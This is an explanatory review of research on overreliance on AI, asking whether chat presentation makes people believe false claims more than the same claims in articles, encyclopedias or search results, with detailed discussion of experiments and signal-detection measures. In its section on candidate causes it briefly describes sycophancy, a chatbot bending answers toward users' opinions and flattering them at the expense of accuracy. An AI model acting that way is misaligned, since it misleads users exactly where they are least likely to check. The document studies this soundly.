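# Conversation and persona effects versus plain misinformation in overreliance on AI

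## What would it mean for a chatbot to add trust beyond its content?

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on an AI system's output when that output is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which compose text by predicting one likely word after another. Some of the fluent statements they produce are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Many people are exposed to them. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information.

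Shao also describes an incident from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google shows with search results, presented an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Anyone who believed this overrelied on AI, but the AI may not have made the difference, because the same person might have found the original article, missed the joke and believed it just as firmly. People picked up false facts from novels, films and textbooks long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot that only passes errors to people who would have believed them anywhere is one more source of misinformation. A chatbot adds trust beyond its content if people believe the same error more readily because it reached them in a chat.

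Whether a chatbot adds trust beyond its content affects which remedies could work. If people are misled only by the content of false claims, the remedy is to reduce the number of those claims. But if the chat also makes the claims more believable, changing the system's tone, interface or manners could reduce false belief even at the same error rate.

### Relying, believing and trusting

Reliance is the behaviour of adopting an answer or leaving it unchecked, whatever the person says about trusting the source. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole despite knowing enough to have caught the problem. Its definition of overreliance also includes handing over a task that one should have kept, which is a separate failing from believing a false statement.

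Other measures are self-reported. A credibility rating is how believable a person says a particular piece of information is, for instance a score from one to seven for a paragraph about vaccines. Source trust is how much confidence a person says they have in the system, site or author in general.

People can easily trust a source without believing everything it says, and they can rely on a statement without trusting its source. A student may say that chatbots are unreliable but paste in the answer anyway because checking it would take twenty minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that trust guides the intention to rely, but so do the wish to save time and reduce workload, and that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear. A patient may have great confidence in a hospital's website and still doubt one sentence on it. A parent may fully believe a chatbot's answer about a dose but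 still look it up because the dose is for a child. So an experiment in which people rate chat text as more credible doesn't show whether they would act on it more often, and a survey in which people say they distrust chatbots is weak evidence that they don't over-rely on them.

The gap between the measures widens as people forget their sources. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are not True*, review evidence that people usually forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself. In the wartime research they describe, a propaganda film had shifted soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after the showing than five days after it. Low trust in a source may protect readers only while they remember the source.

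### The content effect and the format effect

Suppose researchers ask 100 people who invented a device, and 15 give a particular wrong answer unprompted. Another 100 people first read an article containing that wrong answer, and 40 give it. A third group of 100 gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot, and 48 give it. In this invented example, the misinformation itself adds 25 wrong answers and the chatbot adds another 8, and the whole subject depends on separating those two effects.

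The content effect is how much exposure to a false claim in a plain format increases belief in it. Here it is 40 minus 15, or 25 points. The format effect is the further change in belief when the same claim comes in another format, such as a chat. Here it is 48 minus 40, or 8 points. The format effect can be negative if people discount what a machine tells them.

Without the article group, the chatbot would seem responsible for 33 points of false belief, even though an article would have produced about three quarters of that. Without the unprompted group, there would be no way to tell how many of the 48 already held the false belief. The effect of format is also much harder to measure than the effect of content. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the gap between 40 and 48 is about 7 points, so that 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, while the 25-point gap between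 the article and unprompted groups is very unlikely to be.

To make "the same claim," the chatbot and the article must also give the same reasons for it and state it equally often. If the chatbot gives two reasons for the wrong answer and the article gives none, or if the chatbot states it three times and the article once, some of the 8 points are due to content. The most informative experiments are therefore content-matched comparisons, in which all groups receive the same claims, errors included, in different formats.

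### How much people absorb from ordinary text

Psychologists had measured the content effect for years before people could chat with language models, and it is large enough to be a concern even if the chat format adds nothing.

Knowledge neglect is having the relevant knowledge but failing to use it. For example, people may answer the question "How many animals did Moses take on the ark?" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of similarly distorted questions, even though the researchers counted only students who later showed that they knew the correct version.

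People can learn errors from what they read, as well as fail to notice them. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing both correct and incorrect facts about the real world, then took a general-knowledge test after a short delay. Reading a fact in a story, whether correct or incorrect, made people more likely to give it as an answer, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. Participants knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading also made them more likely to think they had known the "facts" before the experiment, even when the answer was an error that people rarely gave without having read it. This last result is a problem for research on chatbots because it means that people are unreliable at reporting where their false beliefs came from.

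Studies in this line of work usually include a baseline. Schwee gives an example in *Reading, Inaccurate Information, and Learning in the Age of AI*. One version of a text might name the Pacific as the largest ocean, another might name the Atlantic, and a neutral version would mention the largest ocean without naming it. The content effect is the gap between the false and neutral versions.

Readers can pick up errors from a text even when they already know the correct answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked participants general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated the stories' errors in answer to questions they had earlier got right, even those they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The effect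 was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not. Schwee, summarising the wider literature, reports that the effect is strongest for hard questions, where readers have little knowledge to check the text against. The two accounts differ on how much knowledge helps, but in both, readers pick up errors on familiar topics.

*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest set of numbers. In the study, 28 undergraduates read a 19-page story whose characters discuss sixteen everyday matters. Each copy contained a true statement about eight of them (seat belts save lives) and a false statement about the other eight (mental illness is contagious). In a separate check, students picked the true version about 92% of the time, so the facts were not obscure. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the readers judged whether statements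 were true in everyday life. They got 29.39% wrong where the story had been false and 14.52% wrong where it had been true. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, got 14.45% wrong. Compared with this group, students who read true statements did no measurably better, and reading false ones in a work of fiction doubled the error rate, a content effect of about 15 percentage points.

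The characters in that story argued for the false claims, for example by saying that a seat belt might trap someone who needed to get out of a wreck. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from persuasion rather than exposure alone. Chatbots also tend to give reasons with their answers, so if a comparison gave those reasons to only one group, some of the difference between groups could come from persuasion too.

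Errors planted in teaching have a similar effect, though they usually don't replace a correct answer. In *Memory and truth*, people answered factual questions, received feedback, and took a final test. When their first answer was right, they answered correctly again 99% of the time after true feedback and 69% of the time after false feedback.

Warnings have done little to prevent these effects. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, but this did not reduce the students' reliance on them. Rewriting the stories at a sixth-grade reading level to free up attention did not help either. Having students press a key at each error reduced their reliance but did not end it. Rapp and colleagues had a larger effect by asking readers to correct the text in pencil. The gap between false and true versions shrank from about 15 points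 to 4.44, though the statistical support for that difference between experiments was mixed. These readers corrected about half of the false claims. They later misjudged 10.69% of the claims they had edited and 26.42% of those they had missed, but they may have edited the claims they knew most about. Bringing the right answer to mind seems to be what matters, though even that has limits. Mullet, Umanath and Marsh (2014), in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, found that studying the correct answers shortly before reading protected people, whereas recalling them from memory did not. The notice under many chat windows that AI may make mistakes is a general warning of the kind that failed with stories. Shao notes that nobody knows how such disclaimers affect public trust.

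### Repetition

People also rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The standard explanation is that repetition increases processing fluency, meaning the statement feels easier to take in, and people read that ease as a sign of truth. Marsh and Yang point out that this habit is generally sensible, because any one true statement is more likely to have come up before than any one of its many false variants. The habit is less reliable for someone who has been reading false statements.

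Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that knowing better does not prevent the effect. People who had already seen the claim that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots later rated it as truer, much as they did with claims about which they knew little. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates how often people use each of several mental processes to reach an answer, and concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge. It is less certain that people rely on fluency before knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a model in which people use knowledge first performed about as well.

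Repetition is easy to overlook when comparing formats. A conversation may repeat a false claim over five turns, while a single article may state it only once. If people believe the claim more after the conversation, the illusory truth effect could explain the difference even if the chat format added nothing.

### Believing more, or telling apart less well

So far the measure has been belief in false claims. That measure is incomplete because a format might make people more willing to believe all claims, including true ones. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, separately from how readily they accept claims of either kind.

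The theory supposes that each claim produces some inner sense of plausibility. True claims produce more of it on average, with a good deal of overlap, and a person accepts whatever lies above some threshold. Let H be the share of true claims a person accepts and F the share of false claims. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

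d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false one, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero for a person with no leaning either way and negative for one who accepts readily. (The formulas assume that plausibility varies equally among true and false claims.)

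We can compare two imaginary chats with an imaginary article whose readers accept 70% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones.

| Format | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Chat A | 78% | 48% | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Chat B | 70% | 48% | 0.57 | −0.24 |

Both chats have a format effect of 8 points on false claims. Chat A shifts the criterion but barely changes d′, so people accept more claims of both kinds and are no worse at telling true from false. Chat B does not increase acceptance of true claims, and d′ drops by about a quarter. The criterion also shifts with Chat B, because c averages over both kinds of claim. An experiment that shows people only false claims cannot distinguish the two chats.

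A lean towards acceptance is not in itself a defect. Brashier and Marsh argue in *Judging Truth* that people are biased to accept incoming information because most of the claims around them are true. How much harm this does depends on how many claims are false. If 5 claims in 100 are false, a person who moves from the article to Chat A gains 7.6 more true beliefs and 0.4 more false ones per 100 claims. That may be worthwhile for trivia and terrible for drug interactions. Moving to Chat B brings the extra false beliefs without any extra true ones.

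### Belief in an error and total harm

The harm a source does depends on both how often it errs and how readily people believe its errors. Shao separates these using two terms from communication research: supply, meaning how false messages come about, and demand, meaning how people interpret and react to them. The format effect is part of demand.

In the earlier example, an error in an article added 25 false beliefs per 100 readers, and the same error in a chat added 33. If the articles are wrong on 4 claims in 100 and the chatbot on 3, then 100 claims taken from articles leave a reader with 1.00 added false beliefs on average, and 100 claims taken from the chatbot leave 0.99. A chatbot that errs a quarter less often therefore offsets its format effect. One that errs as often as the articles adds about a third more false beliefs per claim, and the total is higher still if people ask it more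 questions than they ever looked up in articles. Error rates also vary a great deal by topic, as Shao notes, and are lower where knowledge is well established. So a real format effect would not by itself show that chatbots misinform people more than other sources do, and a chatbot that is often wrong could still misinform people without any format effect.

### Four candidate causes

A format effect, if there is one, could come from several features of language models. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect human-like conversation, fluent and confident wording, and a habit of agreeing, among others. Four candidate causes cover most of what researchers have proposed.

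Processing fluency could raise belief because polished, easy prose feels true. Dialogue could raise belief through interactivity, which means that the user's messages determine what the system says next. A claim then answers the user's own question, whereas static text is shown all at once to a reader who cannot reply. Personification means giving a system human cues such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or a warm manner. It could create social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, and with it some of the trust that people extend to one another. Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, could lead people to accept claims because they match what those people already think.

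Only some of these are peculiar to chatbots. A well-edited encyclopedia is fluent too, and a newspaper columnist has a name and says "I". Sycophancy differs from the others because it changes which claims the system makes as well as how people receive them. A chatbot that bends its answers towards the user's opinions will make more errors where the user is mistaken, and the user is least likely to question those errors. Shao thinks that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone could make hallucinations persuasive, but calls this speculative and in need of testing.

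## Is the same error more believable in a chat than in an article?

Two research teams have shown people the same errors in a chat and in an article and asked how credible the information seemed. Both found that people were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information when it came in a chat. The effect is modest and less consistent for typed answers than for spoken ones. Neither team let participants question a chatbot themselves.

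### An encyclopedia page, a typed answer and a spoken answer

For *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 1,222 people in the UK in June and October 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the researchers used its March 2023 version for their recordings.

Participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what to do on meeting a wolf or how many people died on the Titanic. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings in which a user asked ChatGPT the question and ChatGPT typed out the answer. The rest watched videos of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, speaking the answer. Each answer had the same content in all three formats.

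For each question, the researchers wrote an accurate answer and a faulty version with two to four errors inserted. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the topic. The faulty wolf answer, for example, correctly advised making loud noises but said this would help a person go unnoticed. University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading* describes a similar contradiction in a study of smart speakers, where a passage listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. In the 2023 experiments, each person got faulty answers on half the topics and accurate answers on the rest, and the faulty topics varied between people. After each answer, people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable the information was.

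In both experiments, people rated accurate answers higher than faulty ones. The size of that gap, a measure of discernment, depended on the format. The table compares the formats in pairs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if format had no effect, and researchers usually call values below .05 significant.

| Comparison of discernment | June 2023 | October 2023 |
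|---|---|---|
| Voice agent and encyclopedia | Lower for voice (p < .001) | Lower for voice (p = .008) |
| Voice agent and typed chat | Lower for voice (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia | No significant difference (p = .212) | Lower for typed chat (p = .029) |

The evidence consistently shows that people miss more errors in spoken answers, and the difficulty of going back over a spoken sentence may be enough to explain this. But most people read chatbot answers, so the comparison between the typed chat and the encyclopedia matters more here. Anderl and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people detected errors better in static text than with either agent, but for typed chat only the October experiment clearly supports this.

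The June and October results are still compatible. The researchers based their October prediction on the June pattern, so both gaps probably ran in the same direction. If so, pooling the two p-values by a standard method gives about .015, which is reasonable evidence of a small loss of discernment. But a third experiment with no difference at all would raise the pooled p-value to about .05.

The typed chat also seems to have raised belief in general. In June, overall credibility differed by 0.31 standard deviations between the voice agent and the typed chat. When planning the October experiment, the researchers took this as the smallest of the three differences between formats, so the typed chat's lead over the encyclopedia must have been at least as large. People in June therefore found typed answers more credible overall without clearly becoming worse at spotting the faulty ones. In signal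 detection terms, this looks more like a shift in criterion than a loss of sensitivity. In October, people did become worse at spotting faulty answers.

Between the experiments, the researchers dropped the questions about wolves and the number of bones in the human body. On the bones question, people in both agent groups had rated the faulty answer slightly higher than the accurate one. Removing that question should have made the typed chat look better in October, so the removal does not explain why the typed chat looked worse.

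The accuracy of the answers mattered more than their format. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.22 in June and 0.06 in October for accuracy, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for the interaction between accuracy and format.

In October, half of the participants saw versions without names or logos. Branding had no effect on credibility (p = .973) and did not change the effect of format (p = .911). The reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the unbranded versions still looked like a chatbot and an encyclopedia, so participants could have reacted to the kind of source they thought it was.

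### Trusting encyclopedias more and believing them less

At the end of each experiment, participants rated how trustworthy they found information from each kind of source in general. They rated online encyclopedias highest, and their ratings of chatbots and voice assistants did not differ significantly. So they trusted encyclopedias most as a source but found specific answers less credible when they came from one. Anderl and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they found the same pattern in both experiments.

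This clearly shows that trust in a source can differ from how credible people rate its answers. It is also evidence against the idea that people believe a chatbot's errors because they think highly of chatbots. If people who distrust chatbots in general still believe particular answers, a warning to distrust chatbots may have little effect.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, tested such a notice in October 2023. They showed 508 adults in Germany a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and an invented chatbot, ChatAI. Half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that quality might be a problem. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot (p = .114) or on the credibility of the information (p = .152). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than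 the minimum effect size the researchers had set in advance.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check related to it, but excluding them did not substantially change the results. Participants' ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer. For credibility, the effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.51 for attitudes and 0.06 for the disclaimer. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reports that another team also found in 2024 that disclaimers did not change trust.

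All the information about sunscreen was correct, however, so the experiment could only test whether a warning makes people doubt accurate statements. Greussing and colleagues showed that a general disclaimer does not. A useful warning would also reduce belief in errors. A general disclaimer might do that, although similar warnings about errors in stories did not.

### Social presence without extra fluency

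Anderl and colleagues also asked people how the experience had felt. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

| Format | Social presence, June | Social presence, October | Processing fluency, June | Processing fluency, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 2.49 | 2.56 | 5.97 | 5.90 |
| Typed chat | 3.72 | 3.53 | 5.95 | 5.77 |
| Voice agent | 3.41 | 3.26 | 5.61 | 5.45 |

People felt more social presence with the typed chat than with the encyclopedia, but they didn't find it more fluent, so fluency cannot explain why they found the typed answers more credible. The comparison doesn't show whether fluent wording raises belief, because the wording was the same in every format. People also reported about the same mental effort in all three formats.

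The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another could have passed through a third. For social presence, the analysis estimates how much the format changed the feeling of presence and how much credibility rose with that feeling among people who saw the same format, then multiplies the two. In the comparison of the two agents with the encyclopedia, the path through social presence was positive in both experiments. The path through fluency was negative, because the agents taken together were rated less fluent and less fluent answers seemed less credible. In June, the path through enjoyment was also negative. With all of these in the model, the direct effect of format was about as large as before, perhaps because the positive and negative paths cancelled out.

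Anderl and colleagues warn that this analysis cannot show causation. They randomly assigned people to formats but not to levels of social presence, so some unmeasured factor could have raised both presence and credibility. People also reported social presence after rating all the answers, so those who had found the answers convincing may have judged the source more intelligent for that reason.

The analysis also addressed overall credibility, not discernment. If a feeling of presence raised belief in every answer equally, that would help explain the agents' higher ratings, but not why people became worse at telling faulty answers from accurate ones.

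### An article, a ChatGPT exchange and a forum post

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) gives more recent and clearer evidence about written chat. The researchers showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish. Each participant saw all four in the same format, as online articles, exchanges with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum. Most participants were women, and the average age was 28.6. The topics came from fact-checks published between 2023 and 2025, so the results don't just reflect the novelty of ChatGPT in its first year.

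Two of the texts were true. One recommended soaking the feet in warm water to help bring down a fever, and the other explained that vitamin C does not prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure do not need medication. After each text, people rated its credibility from one to five, with three as neutral.

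| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT exchange | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The true texts scored about the same in every format (p = .514). The false texts scored 0.38 points higher in the ChatGPT exchange than in the article, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.63, and 0.66 points higher in the forum post. (The researchers calculated these differences before rounding.)

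Article readers rated true texts a full point higher than false ones, and the ChatGPT format cut that gap roughly in half. Of the 0.47 points lost, 0.39 came from higher ratings for false texts and 0.08 from lower ratings for true ones. This is the more harmful kind of format effect, like that of the imaginary Chat B.

Average credibility alone would not have revealed the effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had predicted that people would find the ChatGPT texts more credible overall, but across all four texts the ChatGPT and article groups differed by only 0.15 points, which was not significant (p = .199).

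The shift of 0.38 points is a little under half a standard deviation. People who saw the ChatGPT exchange still leaned towards disbelief on average, since 2.56 is below the neutral point, but less firmly than people who saw the article. The ratings do not measure how many of the ChatGPT group would have stopped taking blood pressure tablets.

Among the 146 people who saw the ChatGPT version, how often they used language models seemed to make no difference to how they rated the false texts (a correlation of −0.06). With a group of that size, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

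### What the forum result implies

Participants found false claims more credible in a forum post written by a person than in a ChatGPT exchange (a difference of 0.28 points, p = .032). An explanation that applies only to AI therefore cannot account for the whole pattern. One such explanation is the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people because they have no feelings or interests of their own. It may partly explain how people react to chatbots, but it does not explain why they would believe a forum post.

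Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also suggest that fluent machine prose may hide errors. This is unlikely to explain their results, because they matched the texts as closely as they could in length, structure and scope. Fluent prose should therefore have hidden errors in the article about as well as in the chat.

The conversational format that forums and chatbots share is a better candidate. Anderl and colleagues point to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in a conversation normally try to say what is true. Readers who expect this in a chat may check less carefully for mistakes. This would fit the Polish results well, because checking less carefully would make false texts more believable but have little effect on true ones.

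It is also possible that the article format caused the difference by helping people notice errors. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that people may read an article more analytically than a conversation, in which case the chat and the forum may have had no effect of their own. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody read the texts in a plain format. A person who switches from articles to chatbots loses the same discernment either way, but the explanation matters a great deal to a designer, because the remedy could be to make chatbots less conversational or to add whatever makes people read articles carefully.

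The forum and the chatbot may have raised belief for unrelated reasons. The forum posts carried a username that suggested health expertise, so readers may have thought a doctor wrote them. If so, we could learn little from the forum result about why people believed the chatbot, and the reason could still be specific to AI.

### Accurate text in a chat window

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) did include plain text in their comparison, and they found no effect of format. In July 2023 they showed 606 English speakers images of four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Some saw the texts in the ChatGPT interface, some on a Wikipedia page and some as raw text. They rated each text from one to five on adjectives such as "accurate" and "reliable".

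The median score for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three formats. For competence, the medians were 4.25 for the ChatGPT interface, 4.29 for raw text and 4.33 for the Wikipedia page (p = .998). The format also did not significantly affect how long people spent reading or how well they answered questions about the text.

Anderl and colleagues think the ChatGPT version in this experiment did not feel conversational enough to have an effect. It was a still image of a text rather than a recording of a question and a reply. But the lack of errors in the texts explains the result at least as well. Huschens and colleagues checked the machine-written texts and found no major mistakes, and the other texts came from Wikipedia. In the Polish experiment, too, accurate texts were no more credible in a chat than in an article. If a chat mainly makes people less likely to notice errors, an experiment can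 show this effect only if its texts contain errors. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for any format to raise them.

The result does count against the broader claim that people believe whatever appears in a ChatGPT window. However, it comes from an early group of users, and about 29% of the participants had never used a language model or did not know of any.

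### Text that unfolds on the screen

Greussing and colleagues ran a second experiment in February 2024 with 1,059 people in Germany. This time, accurate text was more credible in a chat format. Everyone got the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, but half believed it came from the chatbot ChatAI and half from a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Within each half, some people watched a chat unfold gradually, with typing indicators, and others saw all the information at once under headings.

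People rated the information as more credible when the text appeared gradually. They also rated the source as more trustworthy and more objective, although the researchers had expected gradual text to seem less objective. The effect on objectivity did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist. Information attributed to the chatbot was rated less credible, averaging 4.96 out of seven compared with 5.38 for the scientist. As with the forum posts, the added belief did not depend on AI.

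Huschens and colleagues and the Polish team both used still images, which may be why they found no such gain for accurate text. This explanation is uncertain because Greussing and colleagues varied the layout as well as whether the text appeared gradually. Their gradual version was laid out as a dialogue, while their static version was a block of text with headings.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides better evidence on movement alone. It uses votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. From March 2026, when a visitor asked a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which the visitor watched appear, or showed the stored answer almost at once. Because the stored answers had once been new, the researchers could compare the same text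 in both forms.

Across 265 such texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared at once. The interface and the wording were the same, so the way the text arrived was enough to change whether people thought it was right. Waiting longer for an answer that was already unfolding brought no detectable benefit.

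These votes do not measure belief. An answer that appears instantly may look like a stock reply when the one beside it is still being written. Ordinary readers see only one answer, without that contrast, so the effect on them could be much smaller than the effect on votes.

The speed at which text appears can also make a system seem more human. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people AI-written passages at different speeds. People rated quality highest at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, and text at that speed or slower seemed more human-like. The passages were fiction and tourist-agency writing, so the experiment did not measure belief in facts, but it suggests that the pace of the text could account for some of the social presence people feel in a chat.

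Anderl and colleagues compared a still page with a video of text appearing, which complicates their results. The movement may have made the typed answers more credible. It may also have made errors harder to catch, because people can reread a page at their own pace but have to keep up with a video. Bayer (2024) raises this possibility in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, a review for the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. Anderl and colleagues assumed that people could reread both kinds of text, but they did not measure whether anyone did.

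Movement cannot be the whole explanation, because the Polish team found a clear effect on false texts with still images. Most chatbots show their answers gradually, so the effect of movement is part of what users experience. It is a confound only when the question is whether dialogue itself makes errors more believable.

### Other differences between the formats

Each team kept the content the same or nearly so, but other things changed along with the format.

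| Comparison | Errors in the text | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Yes, on half the topics | Typed answers appeared in a video, and the encyclopedia page was still |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Yes, in two of four texts | The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum had votes and an expert-sounding username |
| Huschens and colleagues | No major errors | Only the interface around the text |
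| Greussing and colleagues, second experiment | No | Gradual text was a dialogue, and static text had headings |

The photograph complicates the Polish comparison between the article and the chat because it could have distracted readers or made the article seem more authoritative, and nobody knows which. The username affects only the forum. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero accept that their results describe the formats as people normally encounter them, not the effect of conversation alone. They had to compromise in some way, because an article without its usual features would no longer look like an article.

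The small number of false texts is a more serious weakness. The results for false claims rest on one text about urine therapy and one about blood pressure, and the averages combine the two. A home remedy might seem more natural on a forum than in a news article, for example, and one such mismatch could produce much of the difference. The confidence intervals show how much the result might change with other people, but not with other claims.

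The true and false texts also covered different subjects, so the effect of falsehood is mixed up with the effect of topic. People said the false claims were newer to them, and those who found the claims newer tended to believe them less. Anderl and colleagues avoided this problem by making an accurate and a faulty answer for each question. They also used more topics, six in June and four in October, though the odd results for the bones question show how much a single topic can still matter.

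The exclusions from the Polish sample could also have exaggerated the effect. At the end, the researchers asked people which format they had seen and excluded 49 who answered incorrectly. People who did not notice the format were probably among those it affected least. The exaggeration is unlikely to be large. If the format had made no difference to those 49 people, and they had been spread evenly across the groups, including them would have reduced the gap between the chat and the article from 0.38 to about 0.34. The bias could be greater if the excluded people came mostly from one group, but the final groups had 141, 146 and 118 members, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

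The two sets of experiments had different main weaknesses: Anderl and colleagues used moving text in their 2023 experiments, and the Polish team based its comparison on two false claims. Both still found that people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate text in a chat, which makes it harder to blame the result on either flaw alone. However, both teams compared the chat with an article or encyclopedia page, and neither tested errors in plain text.

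### Watching instead of asking

In all of these experiments except the French votes, participants read text that researchers had chosen. They did not ask the questions and could not reply, so only experiments with live conversations can show whether the effect is stronger or weaker there. Anderl and colleagues expect it to be stronger, because chatbots use more conversational language in real conversations and people may feel more social presence. It could also be weaker, because users can ask about answers they doubt and may check more carefully when they need the information for themselves.

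The researchers also measured credibility right after people saw each text and did not test what people still believed a week later, when many might have forgotten the source. They did not include people who had never seen the claims, so they could not measure the content effect.

The closest thing to a measure of reliance in Anderl and colleagues' experiments is the proportion of people who said they looked up facts while taking part. They recruited 1,316 people and excluded 94 for doing this. The proportion did not differ significantly between formats in June (p = .47) or October (p = .71). People found the agents' answers more credible, but there is no sign that they were less likely to check them. However, so few people checked anything that the experiments could have detected only a large difference.

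## Are the same errors caught more often in search results or textbooks?

Nobody has yet shown that people catch an error more often in search results or a textbook than in a chatbot's answer. One small experiment planted the same false details in text from ChatGPT and text from Google, and found no difference in trust or reliance. Other experiments have compared AI tools with search engines, videos and textbooks, but either only the AI was wrong or nobody planted errors.

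### The same wrong answer from ChatGPT and from Google

In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than...*, McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024) asked 199 Americans three obscure questions: what Lise Meitner's most notable achievement was, who wrote the Codex Seraphinianus, and which country exports the most quartz. In a pilot with 51 other people, more than 80% had answered wrongly or said they did not know.

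Each question came with a recommended answer from an "AI-assistant". One group read text written by ChatGPT, and the other read a Google featured snippet, an excerpt Google's software picks from a web page and shows with the search results. To make the false recommendations, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a convincing wrong answer, then put the same wrong detail into the Google snippet. All participants saw a true recommendation first, some saw a false one second, and all saw a false one third.

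Participants started with a 20-cent bonus. They gained 5 cents for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and kept what they had if they declined to answer. The experiment therefore measured reliance as well as trust, unlike the comparisons of chats and articles. But this measure is coarse. It pays to accept a recommendation whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, so someone whose confidence rose from 60% to 80% would have made the same choice.

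Trust did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT and Google groups (p = .34), and the test statistic implies a gap of only about 0.13 standard deviations. Reliance did not differ significantly on any of the three questions (p = .14, .24 and .28). The quartz question matters most because everyone saw a false recommendation, and the two groups' reliance rates on it could have differed by at most 8 or 9 percentage points.

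People trusted the assistant less after being misled. Those who had just learned that the second recommendation was false rated their trust in the assistant at an average of 4.20 out of seven on the next question, compared with 4.66 among those whose second recommendation had been true. The difference was about the same whether the text came from ChatGPT or Google.

McGrath and colleagues also report that trust fell more steeply between the first and second questions in the ChatGPT group. However, the reported F statistic (1.01) would correspond to a p-value of about .39, not the reported p < .001. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the finding deserves little weight.

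### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

With about 100 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Trust scores here had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so that is roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. (The researchers asked each person about trust several times, which makes the comparison slightly more sensitive than this.)

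For reliance, the equivalent difference is about 20 percentage points. The table shows the approximate chance of a significant result for several true differences, assuming around half of participants accept the recommendation.

| True difference in reliance | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 21% |
| 10 points | 30% |
| 15 points | 57% |
| 20 points | 82% |

The experiment would therefore have missed an 8-point effect about four times in five. An effect of that size would still matter a lot to a company or health service with millions of users.

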